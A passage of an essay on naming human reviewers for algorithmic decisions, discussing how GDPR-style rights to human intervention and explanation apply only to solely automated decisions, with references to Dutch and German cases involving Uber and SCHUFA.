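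Naming a reviewer at the first stage can deprive people of some rights. The legal right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions, so a rejected applicant can't use it if the employer convinces the ICO that a manager was meaningfully involved. Metikoš makes a related criticism of the Amsterdam ruling, in which the judges limited the right to an explanation of the software to solely automated decisions. People may therefore not get an explanation when a human formally decides but an algorithm played a crucial part.

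This gives institutions a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, and it makes the difference between real and token review matter outside philosophy. Courts and regulators can also hold a company accountable directly, rather than through the reviewer. The Dutch authority fined Uber, and the German case concerned SCHUFA's duties, not a loan officer's.

A named reviewer helps most when she can reverse a decision quickly and the institution supports her when she does. If she can't reverse it, naming her gives the applicant someone to blame but doesn't help get the decision changed.
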